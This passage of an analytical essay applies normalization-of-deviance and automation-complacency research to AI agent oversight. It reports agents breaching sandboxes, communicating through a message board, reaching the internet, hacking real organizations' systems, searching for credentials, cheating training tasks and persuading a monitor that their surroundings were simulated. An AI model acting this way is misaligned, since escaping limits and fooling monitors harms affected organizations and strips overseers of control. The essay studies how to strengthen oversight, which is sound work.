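OpenAI's standard for many of these runs was that agents were not allowed to access the internet or communicate with each other. The agents breached it repeatedly. The decision of June 27 comes closest to accepting a breach, since the responders knew that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route through the network. But advice from on-call staff is much less formal than a NASA readiness review, and OpenAI's report does not explain the responders' reasoning. They may have considered hacking normal during a hacking test, much as NASA's managers came to expect burned O-rings.

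OpenAI's response on July 5 looks less like normalization, because it treated the compromise as a security incident and repaired the service. The repair blocked the routes that agents had used but did not stop them from looking for others, and they were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. NASA had made a similar mistake when it responded to the failed nozzle seal with a stronger leak check.

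There is little evidence that the June decision became a new baseline. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although one team had seen it in May and responders had identified it in June. This resembles what Vaughan calls structural secrecy, but leaders cannot have come to accept a behaviour they did not know about. Agents had also increasingly probed their surroundings during training, but OpenAI discovered this only by reviewing old records after the breach, so its staff could not have grown used to the trend before then.

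The OpenAI case therefore looks mainly like a failure to pass on warnings, though one decision may have begun normalization. The breach came only about six weeks after the first staff sighting, while NASA accepted O-ring damage for years. OpenAI also did not tolerate every escape. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused a different pre-release model after it left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code.

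OpenAI's rules seem to have been clearer about what agents could not do than about how staff had to respond to violations. On June 27, the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. The company is now writing rules on which behaviours staff must escalate, and it expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

Outsiders have not checked most of this account of staff decisions. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated how the agents behaved between July 7 and 13, the period OpenAI had defined as in scope. The staff decisions of May, June and early July fall outside those dates. The Decoder reports that METR has said a thorough investigation would require interviews with staff. Such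 interviews could show why on-call staff let the run continue, and whether anyone cited their decision when the evaluations restarted.

### Internet access that Anthropic did not notice

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, its Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but the test environments, built by a company called Irregular, were connected by mistake. Anthropic later found another such run, from January 2026.

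These runs breached a stated standard over several months, but neither company noticed, so nobody reviewed or accepted the breaches. Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations the day it found the first suspicious records. This was a silent failure combined with too little checking, not normalization of deviance.

Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the setup of the test environment. It had monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of records afterwards. A small sample is likely to miss something this rare. If Anthropic had reviewed a random 1 percent of the 141,006 runs, it would have had only about a 6 percent chance of including any of the six. Anthropic does not say whether its checks had once been stricter, so it is unclear whether earlier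 success had made anyone complacent.

The standard may also have been less clear than Anthropic's prompts suggest. A source told Axios that the sandboxes in this case and a similar one involving OpenAI had internet access to make the tests realistic, and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). If so, Irregular may not have seen the connection as a breach.

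### Known recklessness and dismissed warnings

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models' behaviour. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also acted recklessly and had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real. Anthropic had described milder forms of both problems in earlier system cards, the reports it publishes about its models' testing. One card described a model that used low-level access to running programs to search for users' credentials.

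This is closer to the shuttle pattern, because Anthropic had seen the behaviour, documented it and continued developing models. Its conclusion that the incidents were more severe but not "categorically new failure modes" resembles NASA's "in-family" label. But Anthropic did not use the incidents' similarity to earlier failures as a reason to worry less. It had replaced a reassuring explanation with a more troubling one, and it added tests for these behaviours.

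Anthropic later tested several models in a simulated hacking exercise that could not be solved within the rules. The share of runs with a severely harmful action was 21 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, 39 percent for Opus 4.8 and 82 percent for Mythos 5, then 31 percent for the newer Opus 5. Anthropic created the exercise only after the incidents, and its earlier audits had not led it to expect such severe behaviour. The rates therefore don't show that reviewers saw the problem grow and approved each model because the previous one had caused no disaster, which would be a strong case of normalization. The rates are also probably higher than in a fixed test, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke harmful actions. To judge whether normalization occurred, outsiders would need to know how much recklessness Anthropic's release standards allowed and whether that amount had grown.

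Anthropic's handling of flawed training tasks meets more of the conditions, because anomalies repeatedly breached a standard and reviewers officially cleared some of them. Automated monitors flagged tasks on which a model could earn rewards by cheating, and people reviewed the flags. In some cases the reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, and flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

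Unlike NASA's engineers, who accepted a known defect, Anthropic's reviewers apparently believed there was no defect. They resembled the hospital staff in Brandwine's example, who assume an alarm is false. They were also busy, since by spring 2026 Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than its systems could check them.

Anthropic took other warnings seriously. In February it discarded three days of training after seeing signs of cheating. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks for problems, and reinstated those only after fixing them. It has not reported how many flags reviewers wrongly dismissed or whether they used earlier dismissals to justify later ones. Without that information, outsiders cannot distinguish normalization from ordinary mistakes by overworked reviewers.

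### Replacing a control openly

Companies sometimes relax a control because they have measured a better one. When Anthropic replaced most permission prompts with an automated check by default, it announced the change and published a comparison of the check with human testers. The results could have counted against the change if the testers had done well. Although the study had limits, openly changing a standard on such evidence is not normalization of deviance.

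The automated check that replaced the earlier control still needs testing as models change. When Anthropic ran it on records of its first three hacking incidents, it would have stopped two but mostly failed to block the harmful actions in the third. A separate monitor that examined models' written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. A detection rate measured on obviously dangerous commands may therefore overstate how often a check would catch a model that gives plausible excuses. If Anthropic kept relying on the old rate despite such results, a justified change could become the kind of drift Rehberger described.

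### Surveys of human approval

Surveys suggest that fewer organizations now require a person to approve an agent's riskiest actions. JumpCloud's *AI Agents Are Entering Critical Workflows. Who’s Governing Them?* is based on a survey of 800 IT leaders in the United States and the United Kingdom. The share requiring human review before high-risk actions fell from 40 to 25 percent in six months, while the share allowing full autonomy without human review rose from 11 to 26 percent. The most common approach, at 44 percent, was automated review after the agent had acted.

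JumpCloud sells software for controlling what employees and AI agents can access, so it benefits when customers worry about unsupervised agents. It announced the survey results in a press release, *New Study* (2026), whose headline said that most organizations had "abandoned" human oversight of AI. The survey does not support that, because 60 percent of organizations had not required advance human review six months earlier and so had no such requirement to abandon.

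JumpCloud also cautions that the two surveys used different question wording, answer choices and samples, and that the trends are only "directional". Other answers suggest that the samples differed in an important way. The share of organizations "just getting started" with AI rose from 5 to 13 percent, although a company that has used AI for a year is not really just getting started. JumpCloud attributes such changes to more realistic self-assessment, which may partly explain them.

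A less experienced sample would not explain the fall in human review, though. In the later survey, 35 percent of the most advanced organizations allowed high-risk actions without human review, compared with 21 percent of the least advanced, so including more beginners should have made review look more common. The decline may well be real, but its size is uncertain because the wording and answer choices changed.

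In *The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI*, a post on JumpCloud's blog, Krishna (2026) attributes the drop to automation complacency, but the survey figures do not establish that cause. Krishna also writes that manual approvals come to feel like a bottleneck, and a company could remove them for that reason even if its managers still thought the agents were risky.

A company that dropped an effective human check to save time would give the same survey answer as one that replaced a useless check with a tested automated block. JumpCloud could distinguish them by asking what share of harmful actions the reviewers had been catching and whether anyone had measured how well any replacement worked.

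## Measures that keep overseers checking, and how well they work

Warning people that a machine can fail is easy, but warnings alone do little to keep them checking it. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Experiments in which people see the machine fail during training suggest that this conclusion is too pessimistic.

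### Training with real failures

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared experiencing a failure with being warned that one might happen. They had 24 engineering students run a simulated life-support system with an automated aid, and told all of them that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, the aid caught all ten faults for half the students. For the other half, it missed two, and the experimenter told them how many faults they had detected.

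The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled nine faults correctly but raised no alarm for the tenth. Among students who had only heard the warning, 80 percent missed that fault, compared with 18 percent of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. While nothing seemed wrong, the second group had also opened about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 for the first group.

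The second group's advantage had disappeared by the aid's next miss, three faults later, when 22 percent of the first group and 18 percent of the second failed to notice it. By then the first group had also learned from experiencing a miss, but most of them had let a fault through in the process, which could be disastrous in a real plant.

The training also did not help students with a different kind of failure. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis for the last fault, 74 percent of the students followed it, and the two groups did about equally badly. In contrast, students in an earlier experiment who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully, but did not watch the system more closely while the aid was silent. Training therefore has to include each kind of failure that matters, which is impossible for failures nobody has thought of.

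These effects lasted for an afternoon at most, so it is unclear how often an organization would need to repeat the training. The training may also make people trust a good machine too little for a while. In the later life-support experiment, one early mistake by the machine made students much less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis, but Manzey and colleagues found that trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover.

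### Handing the task back

Another measure is to briefly switch off the automation and have the person do its job. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested this in a flight simulation with three 30-minute sessions. Participants tracked a target and managed fuel while a program monitored the engines. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes. A second group took over only if they had been detecting too few of the program's failures, and the others never took over.

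Everyone detected few failures during the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual work, both groups that could be given the task back detected significantly more failures than before. Doing the job may have reminded them what a fault looks like. The interruption may also have helped, since people in the earlier gauge experiment monitored better when the program's reliability kept changing.

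Handing the task back to a person for ten minutes out of 90 lowers performance only slightly if the person does the job about as well as the machine. It lowers performance much more when the machine is faster or safer, as with an AI agent that finishes in minutes what would take a programmer all day. Handing the task back only to people who need it saves time, but the organization must then measure how many failures each person catches.

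Designers can also leave part of the job to people permanently. In their first life-support experiment, Manzey and colleagues compared an aid that only diagnosed faults, one that also listed the necessary actions, and one that carried out those actions once the student confirmed them. Students with the first two aids got better at stabilizing the system by hand, while those with the third did not. But students accepted the wrong diagnosis about equally often with all three aids, so doing the repairs themselves did not make them better at catching the aid's mistakes.

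### Planted test cases

Airports have the most experience with planting failures to see whether people catch them. Software occasionally adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, then immediately shows the screener whether they found it. Screeners therefore see threats more often and get feedback they almost never get on real ones. The software also measures their detection rate.

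Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners had seen over four years at a European airport. They compared screeners' scores on these images with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79 percent of the covert tests, and their odds of finding it rose by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in their planted-image score. But scores were higher on planted images than in covert tests, so a screener who finds 90 percent of planted threats probably finds a smaller share of real ones.

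One person's score also depends on whether they happened to get easy or hard images. The reliability of a set of scores, r, is the share of the variation between people that reflects real differences in skill. If a test becomes k times as long, its reliability becomes

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In the first six months, 93 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a rough comparison. At the airport's target of one planted image in about 34 bags, a screener would see that many in roughly 3,200 bags. A reliability of 0.9, a fairer basis for sending someone to retraining, required 357 images. By the last six months, a reliability of 0.9 would have required 728 images, more than any screener had seen, because so many screeners had near-perfect scores.

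An organization that only wants its overall detection rate can combine all its overseers' results. If they catch 80 of 100 planted errors, the true rate for errors of that kind is probably between 71 and 87 percent. This estimate provides d, the missing number needed to calculate a system's real failure rate from the failures its overseers notice.

The evidence that planted cases make people more careful is weaker than the evidence that they measure carefulness. Scores at the airport rose over the four years, but screeners may just have become familiar with the images. Some images also look artificial, for example because a bomb lies at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) found such flaws in about one image in six. It estimated that without them, screeners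 at one airport would miss 12.8 percent of planted threats instead of 11.7 percent, so the flaws inflated scores only slightly.

A more serious risk is that screeners come to expect only planted threats. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see a message that an image contains no planted item may wrongly assume the bag is safe. Airports therefore still need covert tests with real objects. A developer who gets simulated dangerous commands from a coding agent could similarly dismiss a real one as another test.

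### Fewer and more informative requests

If a filter lets an AI agent take actions that seem safe without asking permission, people have more attention for each remaining request. Dangerous requests also make up a larger share of those they see, which should help because people are better at finding common targets than rare ones. But the filter could also let a dangerous action through.

That risk may be worth taking if people are catching very little. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. If a filter removed most of the routine prompts but wrongly approved 10 percent of the dangerous commands, the testers would have to refuse 15.1 percent of the dangerous commands they still saw to stop as many as before. They did slightly better than that early in their sessions. But reviewers who were catching 60 percent, as in Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant, would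 have to catch 67 percent, and the same filter might do more harm than good.

A direct test of this would require randomly assigning people to see different numbers of routine prompts and planting the same dangerous command in each session. The existing evidence comes from comparing early prompts with late ones, or different studies with each other.

Fewer prompts will not help if people can't tell what they are approving. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) studies a computational biology laboratory that evaluates coding agents. It argues that a pause button is useful only if a person can tell what the agent has done and when to press the button. A better prompt might show the command, which files it will change, and whether the user can undo it. Experiments should test this too, because a reassuring summary written by the agent could make people less careful.

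### Breaks, rotation and attention alerts

European rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image review, according to the *News & Newsletter* of CASRA, a Swiss research centre for aviation security. CASRA (2018) noted that it was unclear whether attention declines during X-ray screening as it usually does over a long watch. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (2020) tested the limit in a simulation where one group of screeners worked for an hour without a break and the other took ten minutes off after every 20. It reports that performance did not decline in either group, though the screeners who took breaks felt less distress.

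The result is reassuring about tiredness over one hour, but it is weaker evidence about real checkpoints, where prohibited items are far rarer than in the simulation. In one simulated condition, one image in eight contained a target. *Should Security Officers Be Limited to 20 Minutes of X-Ray Image Screening?* (Sterchi, 2023) examined whether the laboratory result would hold at work, using a field trial in which officers screened bags remotely for up to an hour. According to CASRA's summary, screening for 30 to 40 minutes seems feasible if officers can stop early when their concentration fades.

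Breaks relieve fatigue, but a rested overseer may still check too little because the machine has always worked. Bringing in someone new may not help either. The second officer on the Royal Majesty was new to the ship but relied on the GPS as heavily as his colleagues did.

Cars use alerts to bring drivers' attention back to the road. Alerts work poorly when they rely on a substitute for attention, such as movement of the steering wheel, which the Tesla drivers learned to nudge on time. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes measures something closer to attention, but looking is not enough, since the life-support students opened the right readings without absorbing them. A better way to test any alert would be to count how many hazards drivers notice with and without it.

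### Stopping rules and unexplained anomalies

Measures for organizations are harder to test because researchers can't randomly assign organizations, such as space agencies, to different safety rules. The evidence comes mostly from case studies, and the argument for a measure often depends on whether it would have interrupted the events that led to a past disaster.

One such measure is to decide before a system starts running what would make the organization stop it. Suppose a company will tolerate one serious error per 1,000 tasks, and commits to stopping the system if it finds three errors in the first 1,000. If m is the average number of errors that count in 1,000 tasks, the chance of reaching three is approximately

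1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2)

The rule works well only if every error counts:

| True error rate | Chance of stopping if every error counts | Chance of stopping if staff explain away half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 1% |
| 5 in 1,000 | 88% | 46% |

If staff miss half of the errors, or dismiss half as special cases, a system with an error rate five times the limit has a better than even chance of staying in use. The company therefore has to define in advance what counts as an error and say who may make exceptions. NASA had a formal rule against flying with an unresolved problem, but the manager who applied it to the shuttle's booster seals then waived it for six flights in a row.

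A related rule is to treat every anomaly as a failure until someone explains it. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. The night before the Challenger launch, that burden fell instead on the Thiokol engineers who wanted to delay. OpenAI's planned 30-minute rule for severe alerts would also place it on those who want to continue.

The explanation must also include a prediction that could turn out wrong. When the erosion of a shuttle O-ring reached nearly twice the predicted maximum, a strict rule would have cancelled the earlier decision to accept erosion and stopped flights until engineers had a better explanation.

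Halting operations for every anomaly can be extremely disruptive. Foam came off on most shuttle flights, so strictly enforcing such a rule from the start would have grounded the shuttle until NASA fixed the foam or strengthened the orbiter. An airline that stopped for every crew error could operate very few flights. A workable rule would require a halt only for anomalies that breach a safety requirement, and let staff record the others and investigate a sample. The organization also has to define these categories in advance, or managers can reclassify an inconvenient anomaly as less serious.

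The near-miss experiments suggest that staff should write up a near miss as a disaster that almost happened rather than one they avoided. Changing the wording takes almost no effort, but the evidence comes from hypothetical decisions.

### A safety authority that can say no

Stopping rules are weak if the people who apply them answer to someone with a schedule to meet. NASA created a safety office after Challenger but left most of its safety staff dependent on the programs they oversaw. After Columbia, the accident board recommended a separate technical authority that would be funded directly by headquarters, have no responsibility for cost or schedule, and control all waivers of technical requirements.

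The board's models included the US Navy's submarine safety program, SUBSAFE. The Navy started it in 1963 after the submarine Thresher sank with 129 people aboard. The program covers the parts that keep water out of a submarine and help it surface after flooding. A manager responsible for building submarines cannot approve a departure from the program's requirements unless separate technical and safety authorities also agree.

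The Navy counts 16 submarines lost to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 21 more by now. It has since lost one, the Scorpion in 1968, which the program had not certified. Luck cannot plausibly explain so large a difference. But the Navy also changed its designs, materials and training, so the record does not show how much of the improvement came from the independent authorities.

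An independent authority adds salaries, its disputes delay work, and its staff may know less about the system than the people who run it. If it depends on a program for all of its data, it can also end up repeating the program's conclusions, as NASA's reviewers did with the booster seals. It needs its own access to records and the means to run tests. Passi and Singh recommend similar measures for organizations that use AI agents, including rights to audit records and independent review of incidents.

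### Habits of high-reliability organizations

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study what they called high-reliability organizations, which did dangerous work with few serious accidents. They observed aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later summarized this research as five habits in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). Staff treat small failures as signs of larger problems, resist simple explanations, and pay close attention to front-line work. They also prepare to recover from surprises and let the person with the most relevant knowledge make urgent decisions, whatever their rank.

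In a well-known story from this research, a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship sent its airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day, the sailor received a commendation at a ceremony on deck. By rewarding the sailor despite the expensive interruption, commanders made others more likely to report their own mistakes.

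These habits would counter normalization of deviance directly, but the researchers drew them from organizations chosen for their success. Similar organizations that had accidents may also have encouraged reporting and listened to experts. Carriers have large crews that train constantly, so their habits may partly result from having enough people and money.

A good record can also hide how close an organization came to disaster. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the US military's control of nuclear weapons, which had never led to an accidental nuclear explosion, and found many close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder, probably a bear, that was climbing a fence, and the wrong alarm sounded at an air base in Wisconsin. Pilots there were about to take off in nuclear-armed jets when an officer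 drove onto the runway to stop them.

Leveson and colleagues object that high-reliability research confuses reliability with safety. Every part of a system can work as designed and still contribute to an accident, as the Royal Majesty's autopilot did when it compared two positions that were both wrong. Habits that help staff follow a procedure consistently will not correct it if it is dangerous.

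### Who checks the automated checker

An automated check does not get tired, and the one in Anthropic's study blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. But an organization that replaces its reviewers with an automated check must decide how closely to monitor it. If months pass without visible harm, managers may stop testing the check for the same reason that reviewers stopped reading prompts.

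The problem is easier to manage when the check is software, because software takes little effort to test. If a check blocks all 300 planted dangerous commands, the rule of three gives 95 percent confidence that its miss rate is below about 1 percent for commands of that kind. Engineers can repeat the test after every update, while testing human reviewers that often would exhaust them. A good result does not cover dangers that the test leaves out, and an attacker will look for those.

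Having a person review the commands that an automated check allows may add less safety than expected. Anthropic's testers refused six of the 116 dangerous commands that the company's automated check allowed, but they should have refused about 16 if the testers and the check had failed independently. The commands that the check missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too, so multiplying the two miss rates would overstate how safe the combination is. Two automated checks built on the same AI model may share even more weaknesses.

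Gaube and colleagues propose several layers of human oversight. In real-time oversight, someone corrects individual outputs before they do harm. In systemic oversight, people look for patterns over days or weeks and redesign the system if necessary. Compliance staff enforce laws and contracts. An automated check could take over much of the real-time work while people on the systemic layer study a small random sample of the actions it allowed. They would have time to open files and reconstruct what happened, but they could still grow complacent after many samples without failures. Someone would therefore need to plant failures in those samples too.

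### Proposals for people who oversee AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues bring many of these measures together in six groups. Their paper is a position paper and does not report a trial of its own, so the evidence for each group has to come from elsewhere:

| Group | Example | Closest evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strategic friction | Overseers record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation | Research on other AI advice; users may dislike it |
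| Decision design | The agent completes a unit of work and presents all of its changes together | Anthropic's test of an automated check, which did not cover review in batches |
| Behavioural monitoring | The organization plants known errors in the agent's output | Airport data, mainly on measurement |
| Training and exercises | Overseers regularly do the job without AI | Short simulations of failures and manual control |
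| Workload and scheduling | Overseers take breaks and rotate between tasks | Screening trials of about an hour |
| Role design | People who benefit from an approval do not give it | Accident cases, including NASA's |

Mitchell and colleagues mark two of the monitoring methods as new, and both are untested. One tracks whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. The other tracks whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires. Mitchell and colleagues worry that developers may use approvals to train agents. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident, this training could produce agents that sound confident without deserving approval.

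Another suggested check is to watch for reviews that get faster while approval rates stay the same. This could reveal skimming, but reviewers also speed up as they gain skill. Time spent on planted errors may be more informative than average review time, since the students in the life-support study who caught the wrong diagnosis were the ones who slowed down to examine it.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring people has drawbacks. Employers could use the data to judge performance, and staff who know that managers measure review time may leave a window open longer without reading it. With role design, employers who pay people to examine an agent's work carefully have to accept less output from them. The six measures may work better together, but a trial of all of them at once would not show which ones were worth their drawbacks.

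### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee AI systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used to screen job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, spot anomalies, and override or stop them. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, which the Act calls automation bias. Whether an AI agent is high-risk depends mainly on its use, so being able to run commands or edit files does not by itself make it high-risk.

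The Act, as passed in 2024, set August 2, 2026, as the start date for most high-risk uses, and August 2, 2027, for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, at the latest.

The Article calls for awareness of automation bias but sets no minimum detection rate. The students in Bahner and colleagues' study knew their aid could fail, yet 80 percent of those who had only been warned missed its first failure. A developer could satisfy the wording with a paragraph in a manual, but that would not show a regulator whether oversight was working. Building in planted errors and letting customers measure how many their overseers catch would.
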